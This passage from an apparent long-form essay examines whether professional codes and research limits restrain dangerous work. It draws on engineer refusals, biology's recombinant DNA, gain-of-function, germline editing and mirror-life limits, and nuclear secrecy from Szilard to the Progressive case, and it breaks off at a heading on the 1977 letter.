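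For AI research, the ACM's objection has become stronger. An examiner can ask a civil engineer how much load a beam will carry, but specialists disagree about how to tell whether an advanced model is safe. A licensing board could still test whether someone knows the law, can run standard safety tests and has studied past failures. But it would have to decide which activities require a licence. If it required one for training large models, the researcher could still develop her method on small ones. If it required one for AI research, thousands of students would need a licence to do their coursework.

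A licence also applies to individuals, while companies make many of the important choices. Mittelstadt himself warns against treating ethical failures as the faults of individual developers and wants an ethics of AI businesses as well. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 applies to companies, but it is a voluntary pledge, not a professional code.

### Education and refusal

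Defenders of codes can reply that a code might work slowly, by shaping what universities teach and what colleagues expect. An experiment that shows people a code for a few minutes would miss this effect. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) suggests that engineers who learn to deliberate about ethics for themselves may build better software than engineers who rely on a code. But it treats whether to build a tool at all as a question of business ethics, to be decided above the level of the development team.

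This reply is reasonable, but it makes the benefits of codes hard to test. Refusals are easier to observe. In 1972 the agency building an automated railway in the San Francisco Bay Area fired three engineers who had warned that its train control system was unsafe. Later that year a train ran off the end of the track and injured several people. When the engineers sued, the IEEE told the court that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. The parties settled before trial, so the court never ruled on the argument.

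David Parnas, a leading software researcher, invoked professional responsibility in 1985 when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its planned missile defence system, known as Star Wars. He argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy, since nobody could test it under real conditions before a nuclear war. He had done a good deal of military work and did not oppose it in general. His public explanation gave critics of the programme a strong technical argument, but the government went on funding it for years.

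A larger protest in 2018 was more successful. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees appealed mainly to the company's values and reputation, so the outcome is better evidence for the influence of employees than of professional codes. Google dropped the promise in 2025, which suggests that such concessions may last only while the pressure continues.

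McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen, by contrast, objected to the test-evading software but did not go to the authorities. The cars went on sale, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The ACM's code would have supported those engineers in reporting it, but could not have protected their jobs. Mittelstadt finds some hope in the protests at Google but adds that people who put the public before their employer often suffer serious personal consequences.

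These cases show that a sense of professional duty sometimes leads people to refuse, but not how often. Newspapers don't report quiet refusals that succeed, or engineers who had doubts and said nothing. A refusal stops research only if nobody else will do the work. If the researcher refused to test her cheaper method for a company, her manager could ask a colleague to do it.

### A study that could settle it

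A better study would observe what researchers do over several years. It could randomly assign a few hundred laboratories to three groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would receive a code and regular teaching based on real cases, and the third would receive both, along with a body that could investigate breaches and impose penalties. Assessors who did not know which group a laboratory was in would judge its projects and record which ones its researchers changed or dropped, as well as what they published.

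Comparing the first two groups would test the defenders' claim about education, and comparing the last two would test the critics' claim that codes need enforcement. The assessors would also have to check whether a code had frightened researchers away from useful work, because that could look like success.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 20 percent of projects normally have a serious unaddressed problem, and that a code reduces this to 15 percent. The study would need about 900 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if projects from the same laboratory tend to resemble one another. That is feasible in a field where one conference receives more than 13,000 papers a year. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing, so it could start with a cheaper study comparing different kinds of ethics guidance.

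Even a study of that size would provide little evidence about rare, very dangerous projects. If one project in 10,000 could lead to a catastrophe and a code halved that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 470,000 projects in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A conference could use the smaller study to learn whether its code improves everyday conduct, but a government worried about a single catastrophic discovery would still have to decide without evidence on whether a code makes one less likely.

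## Whether research limits hold: the record in biology

Since 1974 biologists have tried at least four times to prevent certain experiments, sometimes by agreement among themselves and sometimes with a government's help. Their record is better evidence on research bans than anything from AI research so far, because some of these limits are decades old and people had strong reasons to break them. For each limit, it helps to know what scientists had to give up, who asked them to, what happened to anyone who refused, how long the limit lasted and what its drawbacks were.

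### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had a simple way to splice DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories would soon be able to use it.

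In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists working openly in the West complied.

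The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers would later draw up their own principles in 2017. They agreed to replace the halt with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Scientists could do low-risk work on an ordinary laboratory bench, but riskier work required sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also kept a few experiments off limits, including some with the most dangerous microbes.

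The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and enforced them through its grants. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a condition of award for the institutions it supports, so a university that broke them could lose money for unrelated work. Companies without federal grants could legally ignore the guidelines, though most said they followed them.

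In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, used altered genes to treat two patients in Israel and Italy while his university was still considering his plan for the treatment. He lost several federal grants as a penalty and resigned as head of his division. Going abroad did not protect him, because his career depended on an American funder.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Researchers had found that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory and that splicing genes did not turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones by accident. The looser rules are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards that would also remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. NIH was still considering the draft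 in late November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes.

The limits delayed some researchers by a few years. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because American rules required a level of containment that the team lacked at home. After weeks of work, the scientists found they had copied a rat gene that had contaminated their samples. Their rivals at the company Genentech built the human gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and succeeded first. Patients could buy the resulting insulin in 1982, so the guidelines evidently did not delay medicine much.

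The effect of the limits is harder to judge. As far as anyone knows, none of the accidents that worried the signatories happened. The precautions may have prevented them, or the experiments may never have been dangerous. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics see the conference as a way for scientists to keep control of the rules. Few people from outside science took part. On the last evening lawyers warned the participants that they could be sued for accidents, and the next day the participants, who had quarrelled for most of the week, agreed on precautions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. The historian Susan Wright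 has argued that the organisers made the problem look purely technical, a matter of keeping bacteria inside a room, which left the public with little to decide.

The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists came to Asilomar at about the time their government was setting up a secret programme to develop germ weapons using the new genetics.

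Defenders of the conference can point out that Berg and his colleagues spoke up voluntarily. If they had only wanted to avoid regulation, they could have kept quiet, since few legislators had heard of gene splicing in 1974. A four-day meeting that also tried to settle germ warfare and human engineering would probably have settled nothing. Local government also had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of ordinary citizens studied the matter. The board, which included a nurse and an engineer, recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council adopted these in 1977.

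Both sides are probably partly right. The signatories seem to have been sincerely afraid, and they also preferred to write the rules themselves. But the critics' point about misuse matters more for later cases, because a rule designed to prevent accidents by honest scientists does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### The H5N1 papers and the voluntary pause

The second case concerns "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a microbe new abilities. Much of this work is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but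 it hardly ever spread between people.

The first attempt at restraint targeted publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of the two papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals, but they held the papers back while the debate continued.

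In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than they had thought. They had also heard that the details might help people who monitor bird flu to recognise a dangerous strain. Nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, which also made restriction impractical. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, so the restraint on publication lasted about six months.

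Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules. The pause lasted until January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government released two documents with new policies for such research in February 2013.

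Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The signatories were a small group who mostly knew one another and ran many of the field's leading laboratories. Breaking a public promise would also have annoyed the officials who paid for their work. They lost a year of research, during which the American government wrote rules. In March 2012 it issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, which required federal agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins.

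People still disagree about whether the experiments were worth defending. Supporters think the experiments show which changes in a virus to look out for. Heather Douglas, the philosopher who wants research restrictions to be precise, told New Humanist that she had "yet to hear an actual application to public health". She said the critics were worried about accidents, which have happened even in laboratories with the best safety equipment.

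### American funding limits from 2014 to 2025

Accidents led to the next limit. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air. It also asked privately funded scientists to stop, but could not force them to.

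Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them. Five were on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments, which made the virus more harmful to mice but was not obviously a danger to people. The exemptions made the broad rule less disruptive to research, although scientists had to wait for them. The other eleven projects changed, ended, or stayed under the pause until it was lifted in December 2017.

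The government then replaced the halt with review of individual projects. Under a 2017 framework, a health department committee examined proposals that might create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential before NIH could fund them. Only three projects went to the committee in its first five years. NIH staff decided which proposals to send, so the low number might mean that such work was rare or that the staff did not recognise it.

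The committee never reviewed the case that did most to discredit the framework. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had used an NIH grant to fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus grew unexpectedly well in mice. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, more than five years after the experiments, the health department barred EcoHealth from receiving federal money for five years. There is no proof that any of this work caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the viruses in the known experiments were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have done so.

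According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about Wuhan prompted the White House to issue a new policy on such studies in May 2024. It required special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. The policy was to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

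The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement. Until they did, older policies still applied, as Kuiken (2025) explained in a report for Congress, and NIH began ending or suspending grants. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and described signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. So for more than a year, scientists were under a ban whose limits the government had not settled. Some critics of the research thought the ban was too weak, and some virologists had to stop work that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous.

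### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came in July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of such work.

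A project falls under the ban if it meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible, harder to treat or able to infect new species. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. On this definition, a biologist could still breed drug resistance into a microbe that makes hardly anyone ill. If the microbe causes serious disease, someone must judge how bad an escape would be to apply the second test.

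Scientists must first assess their own proposals in writing. If a project might reach one of the seven outcomes, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution assesses it and drafts changes to the experiments so that the project would not fall under the ban. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. Scientists whose funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

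Someone who breaks the rules can lose all current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. If it audited a full quarter at random, a scientist who made four false declarations would have about a 68 percent chance of having at least one of them audited, though the auditors might not detect the problem.

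These penalties are much heavier than anything a professional society can impose, but they only matter to scientists who want government money. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that it needs a new statute to stop the same research when someone else pays for it. Universities with federal funding must at least report such privately funded work every year. A company with no federal funding has no such duty, though other laws still control who may handle the most dangerous microbes.

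The earlier rules mostly relied on lists of microbes and experiments, while the new policy relies on an assessment of risk. Lists are easy to check, but a scientist can do something dangerous with a microbe that isn't on them. A risk-based rule covers that case, but it is less certain which experiments fall under it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". His doubts deserve attention because he has no interest in protecting the experiments.

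Microbiologists worry more about the harm that restrictions could do. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that shutting down some of these broadly defined categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer says the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, states that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. That may help less than it seems to, since researchers often study a pathogen for years before anyone knows whether the work will lead to a medical product.

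The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky research, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. But the H5N1 papers have been public since 2012, and American scientists published the recipe for the 1918 virus in 2005. The policy can therefore discourage people from repeating those experiments but cannot withdraw the results.

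The policy also does not forbid the scientific questions themselves. A scientist may still use a computer to predict which changes would make a virus spread, as long as she does not make the virus and no foreign organisation on a government list is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor how AI affects such work but have not banned its use.

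It is too soon to know whether the ban will hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that projects flagged since 2025 would remain paused until NIH set its own detailed requirements, due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to wait for the requirements. By then, some of the projects had been on hold for about a year and a half, although officials had classed them only as potentially dangerous.

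### Editing genes that children inherit

In the third case, scientists tried to prevent doctors from using genetically altered embryos to start pregnancies. By 2015, CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, had made it fairly easy to alter a human embryo. A child born from such an embryo can pass the change on to later generations, so mistakes would affect people who had no say.

In March 2015 one group of scientists called in *Nature* for a voluntary moratorium on human germline editing. Another group, which included Berg and David Baltimore from the Asilomar days, urged colleagues in *Science* not to attempt the procedure for the time being. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. None of this amounted to an agreed moratorium, though people sometimes remember one. In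 2017 the American National Academies said that carefully supervised trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, which made the limit look more negotiable.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. The girls did not need the treatment, because doctors already had a simple and reliable way to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child at conception. Many countries had laws against the procedure, but China had only guidelines for fertility clinics, with no criminal penalty. New Humanist reports that He Jiankui had forged the ethical approval for the experiment.

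In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about 430,000 dollars, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research, working on treatments whose genetic changes patients would not pass on to their children.

Several American scientists had known of the plan beforehand, and some had tried to talk him out of it, but none stopped it by going to the authorities. The professional norm that Rob Reich admires therefore worked well for punishing him but poorly for alerting the authorities in time. China tightened its law in 2021, making it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the drug regulator from considering any application to try the procedure.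 A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it and that none explicitly permitted it.

Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since 2019. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, but his country's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone further. Pressure on the limit is growing, though. In 2025 several American start-ups began working towards editing embryos, one of them with about $30 million from investors. They said they would not begin a pregnancy until the method was safe. That year three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests that they did not expect the existing restraint to last on its own.

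The ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos has done little harm so far. Scientists in Britain and some other countries may still edit embryos for research if they destroy them within about two weeks. Most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can already have a healthy child by testing several embryos and choosing one without it. A few couples cannot, because every embryo they produce will have the disease, and they lose the most from the ban.

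### Mirror life

In the fourth case, scientists called for restraint before anyone could build what they feared, a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules. Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium.

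A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defences. The viruses and tiny predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists, who also published a technical report of about 300 pages, thought that such an organism was at least ten years away.

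Some of the signatories had been working towards that goal. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a grant for research on mirror cells and gave the work up. Warnings from people who abandon their own project are unusually credible, since they lose funding and possibly fame. They could still be wrong about the biology, since nobody has direct experience of it.

The commitments since then have mostly been statements of intent. In February 2025, attendees at Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary meeting for the first conference urged that nobody create mirror life, and scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year. The July 2026 policy added a penalty by classifying the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no American scientist can do it with federal money. Wain-Hobson thinks many of the scientists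 who wrote in *Science* had this in mind.

The main disagreement is about how early to stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the signatories did not want to stop that work. But every advance in making larger mirror molecules brings a mirror cell somewhat closer. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on such molecules in China, has argued that a living mirror organism is still so remote that fear of it should not hold back the chemistry. If scientists restrict only the final step, they lose very little now, but someone might later be able to take that step quickly. Restricting the earlier steps would give more protection, but patients could lose useful drugs.

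So far, the limit on mirror bacteria has led a few scientists to give up a research programme. It hasn't really been tested, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium today.

### What the limits that held had in common

The limits that people kept tended to be ones where few laboratories could do the work, most of those laboratories depended on one funder, the forbidden experiment was easy to describe, and most of the people bound by the limit agreed with it.

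| | Few laboratories | One main funder | Easily described experiment | Agreement among those bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes, at first | Yes, within the United States | Yes | Mostly |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| American rules on dangerous pathogens since 2014 | No | Yes, within the United States | Disputed | No |
| Heritable gene editing | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
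| Mirror life | Yes | No | The finished organism, yes; the steps towards it, less so | Mostly, but untested |

The rules on dangerous pathogens have been the least stable, with four major policy changes between 2014 and 2026. The government's control over funding was strongest in this field, but it lacked a definition of dangerous research that most virologists accepted. A dominant funder can stop a project quickly, as both American pauses showed, but it can't settle which research counts as dangerous.

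Heritable editing suggests that a limit can hold without the first two features. Many fertility clinics have the basic equipment, and patients or investors can pay for the work. But it is very clear whether a doctor has started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and many people are likely to notice, including the parents, the nurses and eventually the child. Governments could attach a criminal penalty to that event, whereas a criminal law against making a virus "more dangerous" would be much harder to write.

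Agreement among scientists is harder to interpret, because it may depend on how little they have to give up. The signatories of 1974 and 2012 expected to resume their work within months. Most geneticists did not want to make edited babies, and hardly anyone's career depended on mirror bacteria. None of these cases shows that a whole field would give up its main line of work for decades.

The limits were also narrow. Each restricted making something, such as a virus, a child or a cell, and left most of the related questions open to other methods. The Harvard team's rivals made insulin by another method, and virologists can study some of the same changes with weakened viruses or computers. Mirror life comes closest to a forbidden line of inquiry, since the organism was the goal of the research as well as its method, but chemists may still study its parts.

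Four well-known cases are too few to show which of the features matters most, and three rows in the table depend on a judgment about whether secret violations occurred. The Soviet weapons programme shows how unreliable such judgments can be. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspection system. The programme met two of the four conditions, since one government paid for everything and the treaty described what was forbidden fairly well, but that government had no intention of complying. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989.

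## Whether research limits hold: nuclear physics and cryptography

The limits in biology mostly stopped scientists from making something dangerous. Nuclear physicists in 1939 and American intelligence officials in the 1970s instead tried to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after physicists learned how to build them, but anyone with a phone now has encryption that governments once treated as a weapon.

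### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, realised that if each split atom released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split further atoms in a chain reaction. If two neutrons from every split atom each split another, the number of atoms splitting doubles at each step, and about 80 doublings will split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. Whether a bomb was possible therefore depended partly on how many neutrons each split atom released, which nobody had yet measured.

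In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructs what Szilard did next. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team, that physicists might need to keep such results out of print, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. They didn't agree. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. The French heard nothing more, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

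By then the Columbia group had found the same thing, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to delay publication, and their friends proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

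In early April, Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but he also had practical reasons. As far as he knew, the pact came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group, and he doubted that everyone would keep it. If his team published second, it might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. Manuscripts circulating among four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the main result.

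His team then estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5) and published the estimate on 22 April. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart says that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". That may be too strong, because German scientists had discovered fission and could have measured the neutrons on their own, so secrecy might have delayed them by only a few months.

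OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official American history, attributes the plan's collapse mainly to Joliot-Curie's refusal. Weart's fuller account suggests that Fermi shares the responsibility. If Fermi or Bohr had written in support of the plan, the French might have believed that other laboratories would comply.

### The censorship of 1940

In February 1940 Szilard withheld one of his own papers, in which he had calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when a senior colleague made the same request. Louis Turner at Princeton also withheld a paper, in which he had predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new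 element, later named plutonium, that could sustain a chain reaction.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Voluntary secrecy has this weakness in any field, because people can't withhold a result whose importance they don't see.

Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, responded by organising proper reviews. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a few researchers. Breit promised that authors could eventually publish with the original date, so they would not lose credit. Within weeks the physicists had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government involvement. Ernest Lawrence,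 who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. But France was now falling to Germany, and the researchers who had to comply shared the same fear.

Secrecy about American graphite research may have mattered a great deal. German scientists overestimated how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A published American figure might have corrected them. But graphite was not the only obstacle, since German officials also decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and kept their programme small. The secrecy also drew Soviet attention. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

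### Knowledge that is secret from the moment it exists

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* replaced voluntary secrecy with secrecy required by law. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except information that a new Atomic Energy Commission had decided was safe to publish. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years, or be executed if they intended to harm the country.

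Lawyers call such information "born classified". Other military information becomes secret only when an official decides it is, but Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home could have no right to keep her own notes.

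Yet the law did not forbid her to study the question, though it made sharing certain answers a crime. The Act told the commission to support private research, and the section that banned private citizens from making atomic weapons expressly exempted weapons research.

The government mostly relied on requests. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s it asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs, and they did. The second request came much closer to ending a line of inquiry, but only inside the United States. European governments went on developing centrifuges, and in the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used centrifuges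 to enrich uranium for its bombs.

In 2001 officials declared a privately developed method of separating isotopes with lasers to be restricted data. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) describes this as the most recent use of this power and calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

### United States v. The Progressive

A court has examined the power only once. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to secret documents. Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people who knew the subject. His three main ideas were that the bomb has separate stages, that it compresses its fuel, and that radiation from the first stage does the compressing. He wanted to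 show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

The department offered to rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. The government didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information. It only had to show that the article fitted the definition of restricted data and that the magazine had reason to foresee harm, as Goodale (1979) pointed out at the time in *'Born Classified'*.

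In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the federal judge, Warren, barred the magazine on 26 March from publishing the technical passages of its article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", since wrongly silencing the magazine was a mistake that could be corrected later, while a nuclear war could not be undone.

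That argument will appeal to anyone who fears that AI could kill everybody, but on its own it is as broad as the rules Cohen rejected. So a judge also has to ask how much a particular article raises the risk. Technical experts quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought the magazine's article raised it very little. They noted that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and suggested that many competent scientists could derive it from public sources. But Hans Bethe, who had helped design the first atomic bombs, told the court that the public literature did not contain the design.

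A researcher found that the government had mistakenly declassified two reports and left them for several years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the main weapons laboratory. One of them contained all three ideas. The magazine then asked the court to lift the order. In June, Warren (1979) denied the request in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He held that an official's mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and he thought newspaper reconstructions were too vague to have made the ideas public.

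The government's lawsuit had meanwhile revealed that Morland was largely right. A foreign scientist would not normally know whether to believe speculation in a magazine, but the lawsuit removed much of that doubt.

In September, while an appeals court was considering the case, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, containing much the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day. The article appeared in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court never ruled because nothing remained to protect, so nobody knows whether Congress can constitutionally make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

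### Secrecy compared with control of materials

The 1946 Act controlled materials as well as knowledge. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and the enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It barred private citizens from producing this material and let the commission lend it to researchers, but never enough for a bomb.

Two cases suggest that this second control, over materials, has been more effective. The Soviet Union learned the American plutonium design from spies but did not test a copy until 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it a year or two. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that experts thought would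 probably work. But they did not have to obtain any plutonium, the step at which most would-be builders have failed.

Nuclear materials are also easier to control than knowledge, because inspectors can measure them and governments can surrender them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and it checks reactors and storage sites in most countries for missing amounts of that size.

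Secrecy was still useful, especially early on, when a few dozen people had the knowledge and a year's delay could affect a war. It has also been more valuable for methods of producing fissile material than for bomb designs, since a country that acquires a good centrifuge can begin to escape the control on materials. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, because they had a powerful ally or had promised in a treaty to abstain. Control of materials, supported by treaties, seems to have delayed the spread of weapons by decades, compared with years for secrecy.

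### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

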